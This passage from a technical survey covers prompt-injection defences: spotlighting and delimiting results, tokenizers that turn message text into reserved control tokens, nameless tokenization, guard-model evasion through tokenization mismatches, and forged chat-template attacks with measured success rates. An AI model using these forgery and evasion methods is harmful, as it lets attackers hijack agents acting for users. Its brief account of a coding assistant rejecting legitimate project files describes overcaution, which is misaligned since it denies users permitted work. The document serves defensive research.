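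Spotlighting worked better on the older Gemini 1.5, though Shi and colleagues tried only existing attacks on it. On the smaller Flash model, it cut attack success rates from 82–98% to at most 3%. But for two of the three methods, the share of empty replies rose from 6% and 8% to 44% and 68%. An empty reply keeps the user's data safe but gives them no summary. Harmless emails didn't have this problem, and the quality of their summaries hardly changed. On the larger Pro model, 3% to 33% of attacks still succeeded.

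In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against stronger attacks. They tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office tasks, such as managing a calendar or posting messages, while reading tool results that contain injected instructions. The benchmark's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1%. When the researchers used a second model to propose attack texts, score the results and improve the best ones over many rounds, the success rate rose above 95%.

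Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting. They saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompt-based defences and the kinds that worked without them. If the marks had been a distinct obstacle, the successful attacks should have included some way around it.

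Nasr and colleagues say the version they tested put special delimiter tokens around the *trusted* text, whereas the original design put them around the untrusted text. Both are forms of delimiting, so the 95% figure is not a result for datamarking or base64. The best evidence on how well marks inside the text resist adaptive attacks is from Gemini 2.0, where between 65% and 82% of attacks succeeded.

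In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that attackers can evade prompt-based defences by paraphrasing their instructions. According to *PARSE* (2026), a paper on agents that read professional documents, delimiters help against injections that look out of place but provide no signal when the injected text imitates the rest of the document. The marks still show that the text came from outside, but that is equally true of the harmless sentences around the injection. An agent that has to act on some of what it reads, such as a request to confirm an appointment, can't use the marks to decide which part to act on.

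### Results on newer models

Two papers tested delimiting on AgentDojo with attacks that didn't adapt to it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) covers three open-weight models. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses delimiting as a baseline for its own method, which trains the model to resist injections.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, delimiting | Source |
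| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | *Tool Result Parsing* |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | *Tool Result Parsing* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.5% | 23.3% | *Tool Result Parsing* |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7% | 11.4% | Dhouib and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% | 43.9% | Dhouib and colleagues |

Only Llama, the oldest of the five models, benefited much from the delimiters. Attacks on Gemma succeeded slightly more often with them than without. That difference may be noise, but the delimiters had no real benefit on the paper's two other injection benchmarks either. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, Gemma's attack success rate went from 53.4% without delimiters to 54.6% with them, and Nemotron's went from 17.6% to 17.5%.

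Delimiting also made the Gemma agent complete fewer AgentDojo tasks. Its completion rate fell from 84.5% to 80.4% on harmless tasks, and from 64.0% to 55.8% when the tool results contained attacks. The effects on five other benchmarks without attacks were mixed. For example, Gemma's score fell from 55.9 to 50.4 on a test of workplace tasks but rose from 65.4 to 69.2 on a test of conversational tool use.

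In *Tool Result Parsing*, repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better than delimiting on all three models, with success rates between 11.8% and 16.9%. Repetition puts the genuine task close to where the model starts writing, without marking any boundary. On these models, that placement mattered more than showing where the untrusted text began and ended.

All five results in the table are for delimiting, the form that Hines and colleagues told developers not to use, so they don't show how well datamarking or encoding would protect the same models. Later researchers probably chose delimiting because AgentDojo includes a ready-made version. Newer models probably decode base64 more accurately than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, which should reduce the damage that encoding does to ordinary tasks but also make an encoded attack easier for them to understand.

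### Spotlighting in products

Microsoft offers the encoding form of spotlighting in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and still listed it as a preview feature in June 2026. When a developer switches it on, the service converts documents to base64 so that the model will treat them as less trustworthy than user and system messages. The feature is off by default and works only with models used through the Chat Completions API. Microsoft recommends it as an additional layer of defence and warns that it increases the number of tokens, which can push a large document over the model's input limit.

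It also mentions that the model's reply occasionally says the document was in base64, although nobody asked about encodings. This is harmless by itself, but the encoding is supposed to show the model where the document is without affecting the answer.

Microsoft's claims for the technique vary with the audience. In a promotional article, Microsoft called it a powerful capability that helps Prompt Shields, its attack detector, detect and block indirect prompt injection. The documentation describes spotlighting only as a change to how the document looks to the model, not as a form of detection. The company's security team was more careful in its 2025 article, where it classed all three forms as *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may not stop every instance. Microsoft prefers *deterministic* defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail,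 and it designs its products on the assumption that some injections will get through.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, wrote that Google's Gemini in Chrome uses "techniques like spotlighting" to make the model strongly prefer the user's instructions to anything on a web page. Parker didn't say which form Chrome uses or how much it helps. The article also calls the model that reads those pages "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. A second model, which never sees the unfiltered page content, checks each action before Chrome carries it out.

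## How text in a document can become a control token

Tags, escaping and spotlighting all work on characters, but a model receives tokens. Reserved tokens, also called *control tokens*, could mark a boundary that a sender can't forge, but only if the text of an email can't produce them. In most published software it can, because the tokenizer searches the whole prompt, including the email, for the characters that stand for a reserved token.

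### Reserved tokens come first

A typical tokenizer first searches the text for any string in a table of *added tokens*, which includes the reserved ones, and replaces each match with that token's number. It then splits the rest into ordinary tokens. Most open models use *byte-pair encoding* for this. The tokenizer starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that ranks highest in a fixed list, until no listed pair remains.

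Suppose a toy tokenizer assigns the number 900 to the reserved mark "@@", 12 to "Hi" and 31 to a single "@". The text "Hi@@" becomes 12, 900 if the tokenizer checks for reserved marks, and 12, 31, 31 if it doesn't. Both sequences decode to "Hi@@".

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokenizer converts the mark that opens the assistant's turn into a single token, number 32001. With a different setting, it converts the same characters into six ordinary tokens. As with Qwen3's twelve-character mark, neither a sanitizer running before the tokenizer nor a person reading the logs can tell which version the model received.

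Zhan and colleagues tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, by placing six role and tool markers in user messages and in tool results. All six reached the model as reserved tokens in both cases.

Qwen's documentation compares control tokens to keywords in a programming language. But a compiler treats a keyword inside quotation marks as data, because the language's grammar defines where quoted text begins and ends. The tokenizer's table has no such rule. The documentation of llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own hardware, notes that nothing in a chat template's plain-text output distinguishes the template's marks from copies in a message. This is the same ambiguity as in the toy assembler, but one step later in the process.

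Willison was quoting Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who considered the flaw equivalent to SQL injection. The comparison fits this flaw better than prompt injection in general, because a tokenizer is an ordinary program that developers can fix. Karpathy's post of the same title recommended that software never create reserved tokens by parsing strings, and that separate code add them explicitly.

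Components other than models also rely on these tokens. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in how vLLM handled images and video. A prompt could include the text of an image placeholder without supplying an image. vLLM treated the text as a real placeholder, looked for the missing data and could crash. Version 0.20.0 fixed the bug. Both programs involved were conventional, so the crash didn't depend on a model misjudging anything.

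### Two audits of published tokenizers

The usual advice is to turn on `split_special_tokens`, an option that makes the tokenizer encode the characters of a special token as ordinary text. Hugging Face added the option to its library in August 2023. It is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*. Audits published by two groups of researchers in September 2026 show how much it covers.

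Yang and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub and discarded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers wouldn't load without running the repository's own code, which left 256. For each, they ran test conversations through the template to see which reserved tokens it wrote. They then put the corresponding strings in a user message, alone and in several variations, and checked whether the tokenizer converted that text into any of those tokens.

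All 256 tokenizers converted text in a message into a reserved token. Willison had suggested a safer route in 2024, which was to let the library's chat-template function build the prompt, but he wanted confirmation that this worked. It mostly doesn't, since 99.6% of the tokenizers were forgeable through that function too. With the option switched on, 56.6% remained forgeable, and the share varied greatly by developer:

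| Developer | Tokenizers | Still forgeable with the option on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The marks around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning survived the option most often. An email assistant that fetches messages with a tool receives every email enclosed in a pair of these marks.

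Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models with usable tokenizers. Many were copies or variants with identical tokenizer behaviour, so the 400 had only 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of the 67, the option left at least one tool or reasoning mark uncovered, and the median number uncovered in those 33 was four. Those 33 configurations accounted for 255 of the 400 models.

The results can look further apart than they are because the 33 uncovered configurations are 49% of the 67 configurations but serve 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. Each serves nearly eight models on average, compared with just over four for the rest. Yang and colleagues also counted models, so 64% is the closer comparison with their 56.6%.

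The remaining gap probably comes from differences in the samples and definitions. Zhan and colleagues replaced every unusable repository with the next one on the list, so their sample extends to less popular models. Yang and colleagues counted any reserved token that the model's own template writes. Zhan and colleagues counted only tool and reasoning marks, and only those absent from the prompt until someone put their characters in a message. They call their count a lower bound because an extra copy of a mark already in the prompt also adds a false boundary.

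The audits examined tokenizers as published, and an operator can add protection around them, so neither figure is the share of running applications that are vulnerable. "Forgeable" also means only that the reserved token reaches the model, regardless of how the model responds.

### Why tool marks slip through

A tokenizer's configuration lists its added tokens and labels some of them *special*. The table lookup applies to every added token, but `split_special_tokens` applies only to the special ones. In Qwen3-8B, the marks for tool calls, tool results and reasoning are added tokens without the special label. The option leaves them whole without raising an error, so a developer who turns it on has no sign that it missed them.

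The label also lets the library drop every special token when it turns a model's output back into text. This is convenient for an end-of-turn mark, which users have no reason to read. But an agent program detects tool calls by finding the tool-call mark in the output, so labelling that mark as special would risk removing it.

This is probably why so many developers leave the label off, although the documentation doesn't say so. The label is also easy to remove later. In *Remove `tool_call` from special tokens*, a user called mgrella proposed deleting the opening and closing tool-call tokens from one model's list of special tokens, without giving a reason. Hugging Face notes that a token removed from the list is still an added token, so the tokenizer still won't split it.

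Momot and colleagues would call the label an overloaded field because it determines both what the library may hide in the model's output and what the option protects in the model's input. A developer who sets the label correctly for output can unknowingly leave the input unprotected.

The option is also awkward to use, even where it covers every mark. Applying it to the finished prompt splits the template's genuine marks too, so the developer has to tokenize the email separately. Calling the byte-pair stage directly avoids the table, but Zhan and colleagues found that it also skips earlier steps that prepare the text, so the tokenizer drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji. Developers can easily miss this damage because the shortcut still works on the control marks they would naturally test.

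### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues proposed a more thorough repair called *nameless tokenization*, in which reserved tokens keep their numbers but have no spelling, so no text can produce them.

Let *C* be the set of reserved tokens that the chat template writes. Let *E* be the encoder used for message content, and let *E*(*t*) be the set of tokens it produces from a text *t*. The method is meant to guarantee that

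*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t*.

The symbol ∩ gives the tokens that two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set. The formula means that the encoder's output contains no reserved token, whatever a stranger writes. A standard tokenizer breaks this rule when *t* is just the spelling of a reserved token, because it uses the same function to encode the template, which must be able to produce these tokens, and the email, which must not.

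Nameless tokenization separates the two jobs. To build the content encoder, the software copies the model's tokenizer, empties the copy's table of added tokens, and removes a later step that automatically inserts sentence marks. The vocabulary and merging rules stay the same.

To build a prompt, the software first runs the template with a placeholder for each message. The resulting string contains no untrusted content, so any reserved mark in it must come from the template. The software cuts the string at these marks and writes their token numbers directly. It then replaces the placeholders with the messages and passes each remaining stretch of text through the content encoder.

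Suppose the message is "Hi@@", and the template puts "@@" and then "user: " before it and "@@" after it. Let "user: " be token 40 in the toy tokenizer.

| Method | Tokens the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 900, 40, 12, 900, 900 |
| Nameless | 900, 40, 12, 31, 31, 900 |

In the standard version, the message appears to end after "Hi" because its sender put a copy of the mark there. In the nameless version, every 900 comes from the template.

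The guarantee follows from what the encoder can output, so it doesn't depend on a list of attack strings. Byte-pair encoding starts with single-byte tokens and can only replace a pair of tokens with the result of a listed merge. Let *B* be the set of all single-byte tokens and merge results. Every token in *E*(*t*) is in *B*, for any text *t*. If *B* and *C* have no tokens in common, *E*(*t*) can't contain a token from *C*.

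The condition that *B* and *C* don't overlap usually holds, because developers normally add reserved tokens after building the base vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues found an exception in Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose five tool marks have numbers inside the base vocabulary. Emptying the table doesn't exclude those, so a developer has to check where the reserved numbers lie before relying on the guarantee. For models like Kimi-K2, Zhan and colleagues use an encoder that considers every way of cutting the text into vocabulary entries, rules out any that uses a reserved token, and takes a shortest one that remains. At least one always remains, because every byte has its own token.

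The two groups also handle the boundary between the template and a message differently. Yang and colleagues encode the template's ordinary text together with the adjacent message, to reproduce the standard tokens exactly. If the template ends a label with a line break and the email starts with one, the encoder may merge the two into a single token. This can't forge a reserved token, but it means the email no longer starts at a token boundary. Zhan and colleagues prevent such merges by encoding the untrusted text separately, which lengthened ordinary prompts by at most one token in their measurements.

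### Earlier versions of the same idea

Mistral's tokenizers have kept template and content separate for several generations. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that the control tokens exist only as token numbers, and that the spellings in its documentation are for human readers. The software writes the number that opens a user's turn, encodes the message, and then writes the number that closes the turn.

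But other software can run the same model. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the standard Hugging Face tokenizer for Ministral-3-8B converted the spelled-out marks into reserved tokens. The guarantee therefore depends on the program that builds the prompt, so a developer who downloads a Mistral model doesn't automatically get it.

llama.cpp solves the problem earlier in the pipeline, while the template is still running. Its template engine attaches a label to each piece of text that records whether it came from the input, and keeps the label when it joins pieces together. The result is a list of labelled pieces instead of one flat string, and the server can decide for each piece whether to look for reserved tokens. This is close to Poll's proposal to record trust in a program's data types. The labels survive until tokenization, which is just long enough.

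The developer has to switch this feature on, and it has side effects. Some templates build a mark by inserting the role's name between fixed characters. The engine treats the name as input, so the finished mark no longer works as a reserved token. Some templates also put a space before each message, and the tokenizer can no longer merge that space with the message's first word.

Minja, another template engine for chat models, lists the "glaring" injection risks of current chat templates among the problems it does not try to fix. Its priority is to support every major model, which requires supporting templates that assume a plain string.

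### Tests of the guarantee and its cost

Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variant spellings of reserved tokens by changing capitalization, spacing, invisible characters and Unicode forms. With standard tokenization, 27.3% of them put a reserved token in the prompt. The usual option lowered this to 5.1% overall, but the rate on Qwen3.8-27B was still 18.3%. Nameless tokenization lowered it to zero. That method's guarantee follows from its construction, so this result mainly tests whether the programmers implemented it correctly.

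Filters that deleted or rewrote the listed strings also blocked every variation. Their disadvantage is what they do to harmless text. Yang and colleagues measured this with 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the model's own reserved marks, much like an excerpt from a server log. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first mark, count the marks, or replace each one with the word "REDACTED". These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five models:

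| Treatment of the marks | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Delete them | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Replace them with look-alike characters | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

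Undefended models did badly partly because copying a mark means writing the reserved token, which can end the reply halfway through. Deleting the marks left the models nothing to copy or count. With nameless tokenization, every character reached the model and average accuracy rose to 59.9%, though two of the filters did better on redaction.

Few emails contain text like this, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic blocks don't show how common it is. Zhan and colleagues ran their similar encoder on 545 harmless tool outputs from the AgentDojo benchmark, and it changed no tokens on any of the three models they checked. So the advantage over deletion is small for an ordinary email assistant. It matters more for a coding assistant, whose users may well be writing chat templates.

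On prompts without attacks, nameless tokenization always produced the same tokens as standard tokenization. Accuracy on three ordinary language tasks was 88.9% with it and 89.1% without it, a difference Yang and colleagues traced to random variation in one model.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the conversion of text into tokens. If a service lets callers submit token numbers directly, a caller can include a reserved one. If another program later turns the prompt back into text and tokenizes it again in the standard way, any ordinary characters in the email that spell a reserved token become that token. Something similar happened when servers translated HTTP/2 into HTTP/1.1 and lost HTTP/2's clear boundaries.

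The developer also has to put the email in its own message or tool result, because reserved tokens surround whole messages. If the email shares a message with the instruction, encoding the names of reserved tokens as ordinary text stops the email from faking a message boundary, but no reserved token separates the email from the instruction.

Within those limits, a program can reliably find the end of a message by reading to the next reserved token, because nothing in the message can produce one. The model may not find the same boundary, since the email can still contain ordinary characters that look like a reserved token, and in the same experiments models often acted on those too.

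### When the filter reads a different text

Many applications pass an email through a filter before the main model receives it. The filter may be a list of forbidden strings or a *guard model*, a smaller language model trained to recognize attacks. The filter's verdict is only useful if the main model interprets the text the same way.

One source of disagreement is *normalization*, in which a program converts variant characters or spacing to a standard form. Different texts can normalize to the same string, so if a filter normalizes less than the tokenizer behind it, it may approve text that the tokenizer then converts into a string the filter would have blocked. None of Yang and colleagues' 16,415 variations defeated string filters, so this failure isn't inevitable, but whether it happens depends on details of two programs that different people usually maintain.

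The filter and the model may also split words differently. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) examines Prompt Guard 2, Meta's guard model for prompt injection. Its tokenizer removes spaces and then uses *Unigram*, which scores each vocabulary entry by its probability and chooses the split with the best total. Most of the popular open models that Chester checked use byte-pair encoding and preserve spaces. A word that reaches the main model intact can therefore reach the guard in meaningless pieces.

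Chester found injected instructions that Prompt Guard 2 rated as safe and that Qwen 2.5 understood. These were individual demonstrations, and Chester had no method that worked every time, so they are weak evidence of how often the guard fails in practice.

Giving both models the same tokenizer would remove this mismatch, but not every difference between them. Prompt Guard 2 has only 86 million parameters, and Chester thought that a far larger model could reconstruct a broken-up sentence that the guard couldn't. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) tested two guard models that do share a tokenizer with the model they protect, and found that splitting a harmful request into unusual tokens made it more likely to get past them. Someone who can send only text can't directly choose how it is split, though, because the operator's tokenizer does that.

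*Broken-Token* (2025) uses the mismatch to detect disguised text. Such text tends to break into more and shorter tokens than normal writing, so a low average number of characters per token is a warning sign. The check adds almost no computation, since the tokenizer has to run anyway. But an instruction in plain English has a normal average, so the check can't replace a boundary around untrusted content.

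A filter should also run after every other program has finished changing the email, so that it checks the text in the form the model will receive. Cisco's mail gateway, for example, could turn harmless text into an end mark when it repaired line endings. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) advises developers to treat decoded or transformed text as untrusted until they have classified it again.

### Hosted services

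Both audits cover models that anyone can download. When a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders can see the text they send and receive but not the tokens in between, so Zhan and colleagues excluded such services from their study. The first audit's count of zero for OpenAI applies to the company's published tokenizers and may not hold for ChatGPT.

Some services reject text that contains a reserved mark. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the support forum of the code-search company Sourcegraph, krzysztop quoted an error message from a coding assistant that did this. krzysztop was working through a tutorial on language models, so the project's files contained the marks. The assistant rejected the files, which made it useless for a legitimate project. The reply explained that the block was a deliberate guard against prompt injection.

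Other services have accepted the text and handled the mark without notifying the user. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini found in 2023 that ChatGPT ignored the end-of-text mark when a user typed it, but stopped generating text when the model wrote it. The service protected its input but not its output, so text that was harmless as input could still act as a command if the model repeated it. Carlini could only guess at the cause.

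Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Separator Injection Attack*, reviewed security guidance from OpenAI, Anthropic and the toolkit LangChain and found little awareness of the risks of special tokens. A provider may well encode messages safely without saying so, but a developer who uses a hosted model has to rely on the provider's assurance or infer whether the encoding is safe from the model's behaviour. That behaviour is weak evidence, because a model can treat a false boundary as real even when it is made entirely of ordinary tokens.

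## What a model takes as a boundary

Anyone with a copy of a tokenizer can check whether it turns part of an email into a reserved token, but no specification describes how the model treats that token or ordinary characters that resemble it. Researchers test this by forging a boundary, changing one of its properties, and counting how often the model acts as if the boundary were real.

### Forged chat templates

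Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much a forged boundary adds to an injected instruction. Their test agents worked on a user's task and received tool results containing an attacker's instruction. The instruction was either plain text or surrounded by marks copied from the model's own chat template, so that it seemed to come from a role with more authority. They used AgentDojo and a second benchmark, InjecAgent, in which an agent reads one poisoned tool result and may then call a tool that the attacker wants.

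On AgentDojo, plain instructions succeeded in 5.18% of cases on average across six open-weight models, and the forged template raised this to 32.05%. On InjecAgent the two averages were 15.13% and 45.90%. The AgentDojo average hides a wide spread:

| Model | Plain instruction | With forged template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% |
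| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B followed almost none of the plain instructions but about half of those with forged marks. A developer who tested it only with plain instructions would have thought it nearly immune.

Attacks could also work with marks from another model's template. On Qwen3, marks from Kimi-K2's template, which is similar to Qwen3's, succeeded 47.0% of the time, while marks from Grok-2's very different template succeeded 19.2% of the time, barely more often than plain text. Attacks also kept much of their advantage when Chang and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the template's characters. A mail server would have found no boundary in most of these inputs.

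Marks that look the same to a person can still affect a model differently. When Chang and colleagues rewrote the marks in lookalike Unicode characters, the rate on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for plain text. The substitution changed both the characters and the tokens, so the result can't show which the model had been responding to. They also couldn't see the tokens, because they ran the models through a hosted service.

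### The same characters with and without the reserved token

Zhan and colleagues separated the two properties by running open-weight models on their own servers and choosing the token IDs themselves. In each InjecAgent case, the tool result contained a forged system turn with an instruction to call the attacker's tool. The attack succeeded if the model's next reply called that tool.

Encoding the forged marks as ordinary tokens removes the reserved tokens but makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and extra or unusual tokens can change a model's behaviour by themselves. Zhan and colleagues therefore compared three versions of each prompt, all decoding to the same bytes.

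| Version | Forged marks reach the model as | Extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserved | Reserved tokens | None |
| Matched | Reserved tokens | As many as in Split, made by breaking up ordinary words |
| Split | Ordinary tokens | Made by breaking up the marks |

The difference between Reserved and Matched is the effect of the extra tokens. Matched and Split have the same text and the same length, so the difference between them is the effect of the reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues call it the *identity gap*:

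Δ = (attack success rate for Matched) − (attack success rate for Split)

They added a fourth version with plain role labels, such as "System:", instead of template marks. These are the results for instructions to call a harmful tool, with 400 cases per model:

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain labels | Identity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 points |
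| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 points |

On Llama-3.1, the forged turn succeeded in 98.2% of cases when its template marks were encoded as reserved tokens. Adding tokens elsewhere in the tool result left the rate at 97.8%, so length made almost no difference. Encoding the marks as ordinary tokens, at the same length, cut the success rate to 39.7%. The sender wrote the same characters in every case, so about 58 percentage points of the attack's success came from how the tokenizer encoded the marks. Without reserved tokens, the template marks succeeded less often than the plain labels.

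Split disturbs the text right at the forged boundary, whereas Matched disturbs it some distance away, so the location of the disturbance could explain the gap between their results. To check this, Zhan and colleagues moved the extra tokens next to the marks. The gap on Llama-3.1 shrank in one placement but stayed above 40 points.

Qwen3-8B responded mostly to the text. Attacks using split marks still succeeded in 75.3% of cases, far more often than those using plain labels. The exact spelling also mattered. Capitalizing the first letter of each split mark lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but raised it slightly on Llama-3.1.

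The small gap on Qwen3-8B also depended on the model writing out its reasoning before it acted. With reasoning switched off, the split marks succeeded in only 35.8% of cases and the gap widened to about 50 points. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed the same pattern, less strongly. Zhan and colleagues infer that a reserved token makes the model act on a new turn directly, whereas with ordinary characters it must first work out from the text that a new turn has begun.

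A model first converts each token number into a learned list of numbers, called a vector. Zhan and colleagues left the prompt for Llama-3.1 unchanged except for the vectors at the forged marks. When they substituted the vector of the reserved token for built-in tool calls, the attack still succeeded in 96.1% of cases. That token doesn't open or close a turn, so a parser with a grammar would have rejected it there. When they instead used the average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell each mark, the attack succeeded in only 58.4% of cases. The model seems to respond more to a general quality of control marks than to the particular mark the template requires.

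Models learn this response in training. Zhan and colleagues compared three models with earlier versions that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. All three later versions gave the attacker's tool more weight when the marks were reserved tokens, but none of the earlier ones did. That makes sense if reserved tokens appear only at genuine boundaries during the later training, so that the model sees no examples of false ones.

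An attacker who searched for other spellings regained most of the success lost to ordinary encoding, finishing only 2 to 12 points below the original rate on the four models. The gap between Matched and Split also appeared in AgentDojo's longer tasks, where attacks succeed less often. It was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1 fell from 19.1% for Matched to 6.7% for Split, a much smaller gap than on InjecAgent.

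### An earlier experiment that found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already tried splitting each mark into single characters on Qwen3-8B. The probability of the attacker's tool call went from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets from the marks reduced it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack relies on tag-like syntax, not on particular special tokens.

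Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own cases. When they measured a probability, as they understood Deng and colleagues to have done, the same split lowered it only from 99.998% to 99.860% for Qwen3-8B. But the split lowered the attack success rate by 54 percentage points when they let the model write its reply and counted successful attacks.

A ceiling effect explains much of this. Deng and colleagues kept only cases where the attack already worked, and in the matching cases from the repeat, the probability always started above 99%. A probability that high can stay near 100% even when the model's behaviour changes a lot. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

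The repeat would also hide an effect because Zhan and colleagues wrote the opening of a tool call for the model and then measured which tool it would name. A model that would normally have called no tool could still score close to 100%.

Deng and colleagues' finding about brackets still holds, and it agrees with the strong effect of spelling that Zhan and colleagues found on Qwen3-8B. But Deng and colleagues were wrong to infer from an insensitive measurement that the reserved tokens contributed nothing. Even a sound null result on Qwen3-8B would have been weak evidence about Llama-3.1.

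### When the untrusted text is in a user message

Yang and colleagues put the untrusted text in a user message instead of a tool result. Five models had to classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether one sentence follows from another, or answer a question about a passage. Across the 296 items, every attack ended with the same instruction to reply with a fixed string, and only the text introducing that instruction changed.

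When the system message stated only the task, a forged user turn that used reserved tokens succeeded in 99.9% of cases. Nameless tokenization, which prevents a message from producing those tokens, lowered this only to 92.8%. A misspelled imitation of the marks, which never produced a reserved token, succeeded in 93.0%. The instruction alone succeeded in 62.5%, so looking like a boundary added about 30 points and the reserved tokens added about 7. With a differently worded instruction, the reserved tokens added nothing.

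Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B, where the reserved tokens made a difference of 58 points in one study and 0.3 points in the other. Yang and colleagues' second round, in which the system message also told the model to treat the user message as data and ignore instructions inside it, makes the results easier to reconcile.

| Model | Task only: instruction alone | Task only: forged turn, ordinary tokens | Task only: forged turn, reserved tokens | Told it is data: instruction alone | Told it is data: forged turn, ordinary tokens | Told it is data: forged turn, reserved tokens |
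| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

A user message normally has the authority to give instructions, so an attacker already writing in one gains little by forging another. On Llama-3.1, the imitation in ordinary tokens already succeeded almost every time. If the system message removes that authority, the attacker has to make the user message appear to end. On Llama-3.1, reserved tokens do this nearly every time and ordinary tokens about half the time. Zhan and colleagues placed their attacks in tool results, which models learn to treat as data. That probably explains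 why they found such a large gap without adding a sentence to remove the authority.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model. GPT-OSS-20B followed nearly every instruction in every condition, so the boundary and the warning had little effect. Gemma-4-31B mostly obeyed the warning even when reserved tokens contradicted it. On Qwen3.8-27B, with the warning present, a forged turn worked less often than the bare instruction, which no simple account of boundaries predicts.

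Forged tool results depended heavily on the reserved tokens. Only two of the five templates have a tool role, and on those models the average success rate fell from 33.1% to 7.4% without the tokens. Nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3.8-27B.

Removing the reserved tokens had the opposite effect on forged system turns. With the task-only system message, their average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. On Llama-3.1 it rose from 25.7% to 90.9%, although on Qwen3.8-27B it fell from 100.0% to 71.3%. Yang and colleagues point out that without the tokens, the whole forgery stays inside the current user message. The instruction then looked like the user's latest request, whereas with the tokens it sat in an earlier turn, and some models seem to have ignored it.

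The encoding removed the forged boundary as designed, but the attack still got stronger. When a developer puts untrusted text in the user role, the boundary can be accurate and the role can still make the model more likely to follow instructions in that text.

### Recognizing a role by its style

Models can infer a boundary where no delimiter marks one. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer who wrote a passage mainly from how it sounds. They tried to measure this inside the model, not only from its replies.

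At every layer, a model computes a list of numbers for each token, called its *hidden state*. Ye and colleagues took ordinary web text that didn't sound like any role and put identical copies inside the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to work out from a token's hidden state which tags surrounded it. Because the text was the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. If *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the hidden state of token *t*, the probe's output for the user role is

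Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*<sub>*t*</sub>),

the probability it gives that *t* is inside user tags. They defined scores for the other roles in the same way.

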